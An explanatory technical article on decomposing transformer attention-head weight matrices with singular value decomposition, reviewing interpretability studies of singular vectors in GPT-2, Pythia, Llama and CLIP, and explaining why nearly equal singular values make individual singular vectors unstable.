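# Limits of Weight Decomposition for Finding Subfunctions Inside Attention Heads

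## What does it mean to decompose an attention head's weights?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. Each head consists of a few matrices of numbers, called weights, which are learned during training and then stay fixed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer such networks into parts a person can understand, have mostly treated a head as one unit with one job. Some now suspect that a single head often does several jobs. To separate these jobs, they factor the head's weight matrices using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra that yields a list of directions ranked by how much the matrix scales them. It is harder to determine whether those directions correspond to anything the head does.

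### What a head computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The name "Ralph" with a space in front is often a single token in that vocabulary, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next-token prediction.

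Most of the work discussed here uses GPT-2 small, an old model whose small size makes it convenient to take apart. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads. A head's name gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is layer 9, head 6. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLPs as processing information within a position and attention as moving it between positions.

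Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, as a row vector of 768 numbers. A head has three matrices of size 768 × 64, called W_Q, W_K and W_V, and one of size 64 × 768, called W_O. It works in these steps:

1. At position i the head computes a query, xᵢW_Q, and at every position j up to i a key, xⱼW_K. Both have 64 numbers.
2. The dot product of query and key, divided by √64 = 8, is the attention score of i for j. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one.
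3. The head computes a value, xⱼW_V, at each position j and averages the values with the weights αᵢⱼ.
4. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Substituting the definitions into one another gives two short formulas:

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / 8

output(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

An attention head's behaviour depends on its weights only through two products. The QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, W_V W_O, determines what it writes. The head's behaviour therefore doesn't uniquely determine the individual matrices. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, replacing W_V by W_V R and W_O by R⁻¹W_O changes the head's value vectors but leaves its output exactly the same. A similar substitution works for queries and keys. The documentation for the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens,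 a software library for this kind of analysis, accordingly describes queries, keys and values as "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms".

Both products are 768 × 768, but each has rank at most 64 because the information passes through only 64 numbers. At least 704 independent input directions therefore have no effect on what the head writes. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses this low rank to narrow its search, since each matrix has at most 64 non-zero singular values and so only a short list of directions to check.

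Real heads also add constant vectors, called biases, and the model rescales the residual stream before passing it to each head (layer normalisation). Elhage and colleagues showed that one can absorb the biases into the weights by giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals one, and can absorb the rescaling too, apart from a factor that varies from token to token. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) absorbs the biases this way, so its OV matrices have rank 65. The value bias hardly matters for our purpose, because the attention weights sum to one and so the bias adds the same vector whatever the text.

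### The decomposition, with an example

The SVD writes any real matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The u's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σₖ are nonnegative and listed from largest to smallest. Each term is a rank-one matrix and, with its u, v and σ, is called a singular direction. If the singular values are distinct, each pair of u and v is unique up to flipping both signs together. If two singular values are equal, their vectors can rotate within the plane they share.

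With activations as row vectors, applying an OV matrix to an input x gives

xW = Σₖ σₖ (x·uₖ) vₖᵀ

so uₖ is the direction the head reads, vₖ is the direction it writes, and σₖ sets how strongly the one drives the other. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the method to CLIP, a model of images and captions, has the same reading of u and v. In a QK matrix nothing is written. There the score between a query position and a key position is, up to the division by 8, the sum of σₖ(xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ), with u on the query side and v on the key side. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors instead, which swaps the two roles, and anyone comparing papers has to check which convention is in force.

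A 2 × 2 case can be done by hand. Let W have rows (12, 7) and (0, 12). First form WᵀW, which has rows (144, 84) and (84, 193). Its eigenvectors are the vectors that it only stretches, and the stretching factors, its eigenvalues, are 256 and 81. The singular values are the square roots of these, 16 and 9. The eigenvectors are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and the rule uₖ = Wvₖ/σₖ then gives u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and u₂ = (0.6, −0.8). The two rank-one pieces are

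16 u₁v₁ᵀ, with rows (7.68, 10.24) and (5.76, 7.68)

9 u₂v₂ᵀ, with rows (4.32, −3.24) and (−5.76, 4.32)

and they add up to W.

Suppose W is the OV matrix of a toy head whose residual stream has two dimensions. The input (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.8 with u₁ and 0.6 with u₂. The first singular direction therefore writes 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 units along v₁, and the second writes 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 units along v₂. Their sum is (12, 7), the first row of W. If W is a QK matrix instead, the first direction contributes 10.24 to the score between the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1), and the second contributes −3.24, for a total of 7.

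The zero in the lower left corner of W means that the second input coordinate has no influence on the first output coordinate. Neither piece has this property, because their lower left entries are 5.76 and −5.76, which cancel when the pieces are added. So looking at the singular directions one at a time can hide a simple fact about the matrix.

When the attention weights are fixed, the contributions from the pieces of an OV matrix add up to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. They record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, which makes each head a linear function of its input. The pieces of a QK matrix add up only in the attention scores, before the softmax. Because the softmax is nonlinear, how far one QK direction shifts the attention depends on what the other directions contribute to the same scores.

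### Why one head might do several jobs

A subfunction is a distinct job that part of a head does and that can be changed without changing the head's other jobs. Attending to a name and copying it are two parts of the same job, so they count as one subfunction. A head that copies names needs many directions to distinguish one name from another, so a head with many active directions does not necessarily have many subfunctions.

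There are still reasons to expect subfunctions inside a head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and presumably far more than 144 useful things to do with earlier text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head is "large" compared with some of the jobs it could do. It can carry 64 dimensions of information, but tracking whether a passage is in the past or present tense, or in the first or third person, takes very little of that capacity. Using a whole head for such a job would waste the rest. However, a head has only one set of attention weights at each position, which limits how jobs can share it. Two jobs can share a head easily if they need to look at the same tokens or arise in different contexts, and less easily if they need to look at different tokens from the same position.

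The standard test for such ideas is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. Researchers still use the task, and in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) the same model reaches 79.7% accuracy. The two figures need not conflict, since the first compares only the two names and the model can also fail by ranking some third word highest.

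Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. The three main classes together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. The inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John", read that signal and write it where the name mover heads' queries will read it. The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the end, where they copy whichever earlier name they attend to. The inhibition signal makes them attend less to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the heads' OV matrices alone. For all three name movers, the input name was among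 the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads are the most concrete hint of subfunctions in this circuit. Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals to the name movers. One carries the identity of the repeated name, so that the name movers avoid that token at any position. The other carries the position of the name's first occurrence, so that they avoid that position regardless of the token there. Reversing either signal while keeping the other had an effect, and the effect was larger for position. Subfunctions must by definition have this kind of independence, but the result describes what the heads send as a class and does not yet locate the two signals in separate parts of any single head's weights.

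Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single name mover head, such as 9.6, contains several overlapping subfunctions, each aligned with its own singular direction. They concede that they have no formal justification for assuming a link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines.

### What makes the SVD attractive, and what its optimality covers

One practical advantage of the SVD is that it needs only the weights. A researcher who studies a head by running the model has to choose a set of texts, and will miss anything the head does only on other texts. The weights don't depend on the text, so decomposing them might reveal behaviour nobody thought to test. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes using SVD to decompose weight matrices as an active line of work and lists studies of both QK and OV matrices.

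The other part is a theorem about approximating W by a matrix of lower rank k. The best approximation keeps the k terms with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Low Rank Approximation*, proves this for two measures of error. In the operator norm, which is the largest error over all inputs of length one, the error is σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value dropped. In the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

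For the operator norm, counting dimensions shows why no other rank-k approximation does better. A matrix of rank k on a 768-dimensional space sends 768 − k dimensions of input to zero. The vectors u₁ to uₖ₊₁ span k + 1 dimensions. These dimensions add up to 769, so the two spaces must share a vector of length one. The approximation sends this vector to zero, while W maps it to a vector of length at least σₖ₊₁, so the approximation's error is at least σₖ₊₁.

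The theorem is about the size of a matrix, so it does not show that the top few singular directions are the most important things the head does. The operator norm takes the worst case over all possible inputs, and the Frobenius norm amounts to an average over inputs pointing in random directions. Real residual streams do not point in random directions. For instance, Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in models with a wide residual stream are concentrated in a fairly small share of its dimensions. For a given token, a singular direction contributes σₖ times x·uₖ, so a direction with a modest σₖ can contribute more overall than one with a large σₖ if the text produces components along it much more often.

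The size of an approximation's error doesn't determine how much the error affects later layers. In the 2 × 2 example, the best rank-one approximation keeps the term with σ = 16 and loses 81/337, or about 24%, of the squared size of the matrix. That loss removes everything a later layer uses if the layer reads only along v₂, but nothing it uses if it reads only along v₁.

Ahmad and colleagues trained an adjustable weight for each singular direction in GPT-2 small, to preserve the model's predictions on a task while keeping as few directions as possible. The selected directions reproduced the model's output substantially better than those with the largest singular values.

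To find out what a direction does, researchers have to intervene in a running model, which they do in two main ways. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an uninformative value such as its average, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input, such as a sentence with different names, and check whether the prediction changes to match the other input.

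## What have researchers read from the singular vectors of attention heads?

Most of the case for decomposing attention heads comes from reading the singular vectors, without changing the model. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black took the SVD of weight matrices in GPT-2 medium and found that many of the vectors corresponded to recognisable topics, such as fire or newspapers. Researchers have since done the same with QK matrices and with models of images, and have used language models to label the vectors.

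### Token lists from GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Millidge and Black's procedure for one head is short:

1. Compute the OV matrix and take its SVD.
2. Choose a singular direction and keep v, the direction the head writes.
3. Multiply v by the unembedding matrix, the one that produces the model's logits, to get a score for every token.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores and see whether they have anything in common.

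The sign of v is arbitrary, so each direction has two lists, one for v and one for −v.

Many of the examples come from layer 22. In head 22.10, the second vector's list is about writing, the third and fourth are about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. Head 22.8 covers countries, cities and other places, but one of its vectors is about computer operating systems. Head 22.3 has no common theme. It has separate vectors for cold, for rain, for killing and the undead, and for dogs, and another with fire and ice at opposite ends. If each of these vectors corresponded to a separate job, 22.3 would be a good example of a head with several subfunctions.

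Millidge and Black estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable, but they only counted interpretable directions in MLP matrices. They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices, which took about six hours. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. Labelling 50 directions per attention head would have meant 19,200 labels and about 100 hours of work. They had the impression that OV vectors often start to lose coherence around the thirtieth, so the percentage for heads may well be lower.

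The two sets of MLP labels also disagreed. In the hand labels, the first vector was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and the later ones were less clear. GPT-3 rated about the same share of vectors readable at every rank up to 30. It also tended to invent meanings for unreadable lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

Millidge and Black report other failures of their method. A head's first singular vector often gives only a list of the most common words, or sometimes the rarest. In the first few layers, most vectors are unreadable. They never got readable lists from QK matrices, and they suspect this is because attention depends more on syntax than on meaning. It may also be partly for the simpler reason that a QK matrix writes nothing to the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect its vectors to make sense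 when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

### From a token list to a function

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and got lists with no theme. The control addresses the worry that people can find a theme in any list of words, but it doesn't show that the head processes meaning.

A matrix can have singular vectors that people read as topics even if it doesn't process anything. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, is an example. It starts from a table with a row for each word, a column for each document, and in each cell the number of times that word occurs in that document, usually with common words weighted down. The SVD of this table gives dimensions that people can read as topics, at least after a further rotation of the axes, because related words, such as words about newspapers, turn up in the same documents.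 A language model's unembedding matrix presumably reflects similar statistics, so a head's output will read as a topic whenever it lines up with a cluster of related words. One reply is that much of what we call meaning may be just this kind of association. In that case the lists of words do show content, but they still don't show what the head does with it.

A token list also leaves out most of what makes up a job, including where the head attends and what it reads there. A direction can have a clear token list and still contribute nothing to the task under study. The list also doesn't show whether the head makes the listed words more or less likely. In a head that copies names, the u and v of the direction for a given name both point towards that name. In a head that suppresses names already in the text, u points towards the name and v points away from it. Since every direction has one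 list for v and another for −v, the two heads can have identical lists even though they do opposite things. The best-known suppression head is 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, compared token lists with measured effects in Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Their prompts state a falsehood, for instance that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. For each head they measured how far its output favoured the true answer over the false one, separately for different kinds of answer. The results for individual heads were mixed:

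- Head 20.18 favours the true answer mainly when it is not an organisation. Its lists are about places and languages, which fits.
- Head 21.7 has its effect mainly when the answer is an organisation, but its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies.
- Head 15.17 supports the false answer more than any other head, and its lists contain little beyond grammatical words.

Campregher and colleagues still treat the lists as support for their measurements, and point out that head 21.7 has a much smaller effect than head 20.18. But someone who had only the lists would have got the topic right for head 20.18 and wrong for head 21.7, and would have had no basis for guessing the topic of head 15.17.

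### Query and key directions in pairs

QK matrices are easier to interpret from their inputs. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed the QK matrices of 16 models that treat patches of an image as tokens. They read each singular direction as a pair, in which a patch that lines up with u attends more to patches that line up with v. To interpret a pair, they coloured an image red where the patches line up with u and cyan where they line up with v. They describe many of the pairs as meaningful because they link, for example, two parts of an object, or an object and its background.

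Pan and colleagues also compared the weights with the models' behaviour. Patches attend to similar patches if u and v point the same way, and to something different if u and v are at right angles. The researchers averaged the cosine between u and v, weighting each pair by its singular value. The average was high in early layers and lower in later ones, and in some models it fell to zero in the middle layers. They also recorded attention on 2,001 images, each showing one odd object among a group of similar ones. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and patches in later layers attended increasingly to other objects and the background. The two measures also agree on an exception, SimMIM, a model that learns by filling in masked patches. Both show its attention shifting back towards similar patches in the last layers, and both show that this shift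 disappears after further training on classification.

This is good evidence that the QK matrix as a whole reflects what the model does, but it isn't evidence about individual singular vectors. The sum of σ(u·v) over all the pairs is the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), so the weighted average is the trace divided by the sum of the singular values. That average doesn't depend on which vectors the SVD returns. In the 2 × 2 example it is 24/25, or 0.96.

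There is some evidence that the top pairs account for much of what a head does. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how much each of a head's 64 pairs contributes to the interactions between patches, averaged over many images. In a model trained on labelled images, the interaction was concentrated in a few of the top pairs.

### Phrases for CLIP's heads

CLIP places images and captions in one shared space, so researchers can compare a direction in that space with any phrase. *From Weights to Concepts*, a paper at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, uses this in a method called SITH. The paper applies SITH to the last four layers of CLIP's image model, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, or 4,096 directions in all. SITH projects each v into the shared space and describes it as a weighted sum of phrases from ConceptNet, a database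 of 1.35 million concepts.

SITH describes v with a few phrases, say five, chosen one at a time. It starts with the phrase nearest to v. After each choice, it works out which part of v is still unexplained, then picks the next phrase partly for its fit to that part and partly for its similarity to the phrases already chosen. Taking only the phrases nearest to v would give a coherent description, but it would capture only a narrow part of the vector.

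The phrases for the top vector of head 23.8 are "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two more about red. For head 20.4 they are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which all seem to relate to the number two. A whole head often has a theme, such as colours for 23.8, materials for 23.0 and letters of the alphabet for 23.11.

Other labels in *From Weights to Concepts* are harder to interpret. One vector in head 22.3 has the labels "controlling wrist", "short jacket", "cool tankards", "small mug" and "wrist timepiece". A direction can be puzzling even when both of its labels are clear. One direction in head 23.8 reads orange and writes purple, so calling it the purple direction would leave out what it reads.

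GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of the phrase sets from 1 to 5, and SITH balanced coherence and accuracy better than two other ways of choosing phrases. But SITH selects phrases partly for coherence, so a high rating partly reflects the selection rule. Even with 50 phrases, SITH could not fully reconstruct every vector, and its accuracy was lower in earlier layers. One likely reason is that later layers keep changing the residual stream, so the model's final projection is a poor guide to what an early head writes. The same problem applies to Millidge and Black's token lists.

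In a second check, the researchers searched a large image collection for the images that lined up best with each vector, and a vision model judged how well these matched the phrases. The scores were high in all four layers and highest in the last. This is less convincing than it looks because CLIP's training puts images close to the captions that describe them, so the nearest images and phrases might agree for almost any direction in the shared space, not only for singular vectors. Testing this would require labelling random directions too, but *From Weights to Concepts* compares its labels only with those from other labelling methods.

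### Automatic labels and their scores

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) labelled singular vectors in Llama 3.2-1B by looking at the text that activates them. They took the top three directions of the QK and OV matrices in each of the model's 512 heads. Each direction has two vectors and each vector has two signs, which makes 12,288 candidates.

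For each candidate vector, the researchers scanned five million tokens of text and collected the 16 examples that lined up with it most strongly. A language model then wrote a short explanation of what these examples had in common. To score the explanation, they used it to predict which of 28 examples activate the vector (8 do). The score is F1, which combines the share of activating examples found with the share of positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1, and random prediction gets 0.143.

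Head 11.25 is their most striking example. The query side of its second QK direction responds to words about festivals (0.96), and the key side to months, holidays and seasonal events (1.00). On the reading side of its OV matrix, one vector responds to Christmas (0.93) and another to pumpkin spice and Halloween (0.96). But the query side of its first QK direction responds to phrases like "from" followed by a place (0.85), and the key side to a mixture of "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations such as NY (0.67). If the labels are right, the head deals with both holidays and places, as one would expect of a head with two subfunctions.

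These are selected examples, though. The main table covers three heads out of 512, and Cho and colleagues say they used AI to find features to use as illustrations. Many of the other vectors scored zero, possibly because their role is too abstract to show up in particular words. The explanations also come from the strongest activations in a very large sample, so they may not describe what a vector does at typical activation strengths.

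Cho and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a vector is worth interpreting. They cite 2026 work by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, in which automatic labelling produced plausible explanations even for random features. They base their own case for the singular vectors on the vectors' place in the weights and on an ablation.

A fairer test would compare singular vectors with other directions from the same head. Millidge and Black's random matrices are too easy a comparison because they contain nothing a model has learned. One could instead mix a head's top few v's in random proportions, keep the new vectors at right angles to each other, and have someone label both sets without knowing which is which. If the mixtures are just as easy to interpret, the themes belong to the whole space the head writes to, and there is no special reason to think the SVD divided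 that space correctly. This matters more because researchers dispute whether the singular values in GPT-2 medium's heads are far enough apart to single out individual vectors. In head 22.10, neighbouring vectors are all about writing and recording, so mixtures might well be as easy to interpret as the originals. A mixture of rain and the undead in head 22.3 should be noticeably harder to interpret.

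## Why do singular vectors become unstable when singular values are nearly equal?

If two of a head's singular values are exactly equal, infinitely many pairs of singular vectors are equally valid for them. Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near ties are common, and a tiny change in the weights can then rotate the vectors by a large angle. For example, a direction that seems to represent newspapers and another that seems to represent recordings might become two directions that each mix both topics.

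This instability matters even though a trained model's weights are fixed, because those weights are partly accidental. They depend on the random starting values, the order of the training texts and the step at which training stopped. If slightly different weights would give the head almost the same behavior but very different singular vectors, those vectors are a poor guide to what the head has learned.

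### Exact ties

Suppose two singular directions share the value σ, so that together they contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) to the matrix. Pick any angle θ, write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, and turn both pairs of vectors by that angle:

a₁ = c u₁ + s u₂,  a₂ = −s u₁ + c u₂

b₁ = c v₁ + s v₂,  b₂ = −s v₁ + c v₂

Multiplying out the new rank-one terms gives

a₁b₁ᵀ = c² u₁v₁ᵀ + cs u₁v₂ᵀ + cs u₂v₁ᵀ + s² u₂v₂ᵀ

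a₂b₂ᵀ = s² u₁v₁ᵀ − cs u₁v₂ᵀ − cs u₂v₁ᵀ + c² u₂v₂ᵀ

The mixed terms in the sum cancel, and because c² + s² = 1, the sum reduces to u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ. The a's are still perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the b's, so they form another valid SVD of the same matrix. The u's and v's have to turn by the same angle, since otherwise the mixed terms don't cancel. The argument extends to any number of equal singular values. If all 64 singular values of a head were equal, any set of 64 perpendicular unit vectors in the space the head reads from could serve as its u's.

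When the two values differ, the mixed terms leave a remainder, so the turned vectors belong to a slightly different matrix. The two matrices differ by exactly (σ₁ − σ₂) sin θ in the operator norm. For values of 10 and 9.9, a suitable change of size 0.07 can therefore turn the vectors by 45 degrees, while for values of 10 and 5 the same turn takes a change of size 3.5.

### A near tie worked out

Take the matrix diag(10, 9.9), which has 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now add 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries. The result is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its u's and v's are the same, and the angle they have turned through satisfies

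tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (10 − 9.9) = 2

which gives θ ≈ 32 degrees. The vector that was (1, 0) is now about (0.85, 0.53), a substantial blend of the two original directions. If the starting matrix is diag(10, 5), the same added entries give tan 2θ = 0.2/5 = 0.04, and the vectors turn by only about 1 degree.

The singular values themselves barely change in the near tie, going from 10 and 9.9 to about 10.06 and 9.84. *Conditioning*, a page in Netlib's archive of numerical software, explains that changing any matrix by at most ε in norm changes each singular value by at most ε. The singular values can therefore be reliable even when the singular vectors are not.

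Some small changes barely turn the singular vectors even when the singular values are nearly equal. For example, adding 0.1 to one off-diagonal entry of diag(10, 9.9) and −0.1 to the other turns the u's and v's by only 0.3 degrees, in opposite directions, although the added matrix is the same size as before. The last column below gives the upper limit on the turn from Wedin's theorem, which comes next.

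| Starting matrix | Off-diagonal entries added | Actual turn | Limit from Wedin's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 5) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.1° | 1.1° |
| diag(10, 9.9) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 32° | 38° |
| diag(10, 9.9) | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.3° | no limit |

### Wedin's theorem

Wedin published a general bound in 1972. Let W be the original matrix and W + E the changed one. Choose the top r singular directions of W, put their u's in the columns of a matrix U₀ and their v's in the columns of V₀, and compare the spaces they span with the corresponding spaces for W + E. Let θ be the largest angle between old and new, on whichever side has turned further. In the form that *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses, the theorem is

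sin θ ≤ max(‖E V₀‖, ‖Eᵀ U₀‖) / Δ ≤ ‖E‖ / Δ

The double bars denote the operator norm. ‖E V₀‖ and ‖Eᵀ U₀‖ measure how strongly the change E acts on the chosen directions, so any part of E that doesn't act on those directions doesn't affect these norms. Δ is the spectral gap, here the smallest difference between a singular value of W inside the chosen group and a singular value of W + E outside it, and the theorem applies only if Δ is above zero. The last expression uses the size of the whole change, which is easier to estimate but gives a looser bound.

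Computing Δ this way requires the singular values of the changed matrix. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version of the bound that needs only the gap between the original matrix's singular values. This version requires ‖E‖ to be smaller than that gap, subtracts ‖E‖ from the gap in the denominator, and multiplies the bound by √2.

The better-known Davis–Kahan theorem makes the same kind of statement about the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) describes Wedin's theorem as its analogue for singular vectors, with one error term for the u side and one for the v side. The link between them is a larger symmetric matrix with W in the upper right corner, Wᵀ in the lower left, and zeros elsewhere. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the singular values of W and their negatives, and its eigenvectors are the u's and v's stacked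 together.

Wedin's theorem gives an upper bound on how far the singular vectors can turn, so a small gap removes a guarantee that they will stay put but doesn't prove that they will move. In the last row of the table, the bound on sin θ is slightly above 1, which rules out no angle, yet the vectors hardly turn. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about E, because the pure rotation in the tie argument reaches it exactly. A small gap therefore proves that *some* small change would mix the vectors, but not that a given source of error produces that change.

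Random errors usually disturb singular vectors less than worst-case errors do, because in a space of 768 dimensions most of a random change lies outside the two nearly tied directions. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives bounds for random noise that stay informative when the gap is much smaller than the singular value, where Wedin's bound becomes loose or uninformative. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) refines Wedin's theorem by bounding the u side and the v side separately, and also covers individual singular vectors.

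### The dispute over GPT-2 medium

A reader raised the problem of near ties in a comment under Millidge and Black's post. The post included a plot of one OV matrix's singular values, nearly all of which looked to be about 10 or about 0. The comment argued that, if so, the matrix is close to a projection, which keeps the part of its input that lies in a certain space and discards the rest. The spaces the head reads from and writes to would then be meaningful, but the individual singular vectors would be mixed together and have little meaning on their own.

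The authors accepted the mathematics but said the plot was misleading. It extended past the 64th singular value, where the values of a head's OV matrix drop to almost nothing, and on a logarithmic scale that drop made the earlier values look flat. They replotted only the first 64 values, which decay roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and thought none was close enough to its neighbours to make the singular vectors unstable. They added that the spectra look very similar from head to head.

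To test this reply, suppose a head has 64 singular values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10 down to 0.6 (invented values that fit the description). Each is then about 4% smaller than the one before. The bound in Wedin's theorem depends on absolute gaps, which shrink from about 0.4 at the top to about 0.03 at the bottom, even though the spacing looks steady on a logarithmic plot. Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the linear algebra library LAPACK, also gives the error of a singular vector in terms of the absolute gap. The relative gap replaces it only for bidiagonal matrices, whose non-zero entries all lie on the main diagonal and one diagonal next to it, and OV matrices don't have this form.

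Whether gaps of this size are a problem depends on the source of the error. Rounding to 32 bits changes each entry by less than one part in ten million, which would turn even the last vectors in the illustration by less than a hundredth of a degree. Rounding to bfloat16, a much coarser format common in machine learning, changes each entry by up to 0.4%. If those errors behave like independent random numbers, the vectors should typically turn by less than one degree. So rounding does not undermine the authors' reply.

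A larger change of about 0.3, or 3% of the largest singular value, could mix the top two singular vectors at 45 degrees. At the bottom of the list, a change of 0.02, or 0.2% of the largest value, could mix vectors just as much. If the weights contain errors with a norm of 0.1, Wedin's theorem guarantees nothing about individual vectors in roughly the lower half of the list. The top few vectors may be more stable than these estimates imply, because Millidge and Black found that the first few singular values fall faster than exponentially.

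The token lists are some indirect evidence for the authors' view. If accidents of training had thoroughly mixed the vectors of head 22.3, its unrelated themes would probably not have appeared on separate vectors.

### Spectra that researchers have measured

Ahmad and colleagues list singular values for some directions in GPT-2 small. The top two OV singular values of head 9.7 are close, at 9.23 and 8.87. The token list for 9.23 has "their" and "they" at the top, and the list for 8.87 has "his" and "he". The gap of 0.36 is about 4% of the larger value, which is about the same relative spacing as in the illustration. A suitable change of size 0.25 to the matrix would rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and each list would then presumably contain both kinds of pronoun.

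Even a smaller turn could change the interpretation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly each direction responds in sentences that call for "he" and in sentences that call for "she". The "his" direction averages 0.115 in "he" sentences and −0.453 in "she" sentences, a difference of 0.568. The "their" direction averages −0.334 and −0.174, a difference of −0.160, so it also carries some information about gender. Turning the pair by about 16 degrees would put all of the average difference between the two kinds of sentence in one direction and none in the other. A change to the weights of size 0.1, about 1% of the head's largest singular value, could cause that turn. Someone who decomposed the changed weights could then report one direction for gender and another that ignores it, and this interpretation would be as well supported as "his" and "their".

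Mixing is less of a concern in head 10.9. Its top two singular values, 9.15 and 7.87, are more than three times as far apart, and because both token lists consist of feminine pronouns, the labels would hardly change even if the two vectors did mix.

These numbers come from OV matrices that include the biases as an extra row. Without that row, the OV matrix of head 9.7 has slightly different singular values and vectors. When singular values are nearly equal, this preprocessing choice could affect which directions a researcher labels.

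The singular values of QK matrices in GPT-2 small seem more closely spaced. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still in progress, reports that for most heads the largest squared singular value is about 4 times the smallest non-zero one, so the singular values span only a factor of about 2. With 64 values in that range, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.8% of the largest value, compared with the 4% gap at the top of head 9.7's OV matrix. In head 1.0, however, a few values stand well above the rest, and their vectors should be much more stable. The values of head 7.6 closely match those of a product of random query and key matrices.

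The post measures how flat a spectrum is with the participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, which equals 64 if all of a head's singular values are equal and 1 if a single value dominates. Most heads in GPT-2 small have ratios close to the random prediction. Larger models in the comparison, which includes the Pythia family from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, tend to have lower ratios relative to head dimension, so their leading directions may be easier to separate than those of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium's QK matrices also have a far wider range of singular values than GPT-2 small's, but a few values near zero could explain that even if the others are no better separated.

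*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) made a related comparison between the spectra of individual weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B and the spectrum of a random matrix. Some types of matrix differ substantially from the random spectrum and others stay close to it, consistently across the three models. A random-looking spectrum is a warning sign because the singular values give no evidence that training has singled out particular directions. It doesn't prove that the directions are random, because a matrix can have any set of singular values with any set of perpendicular singular vectors.

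### What survives a near tie

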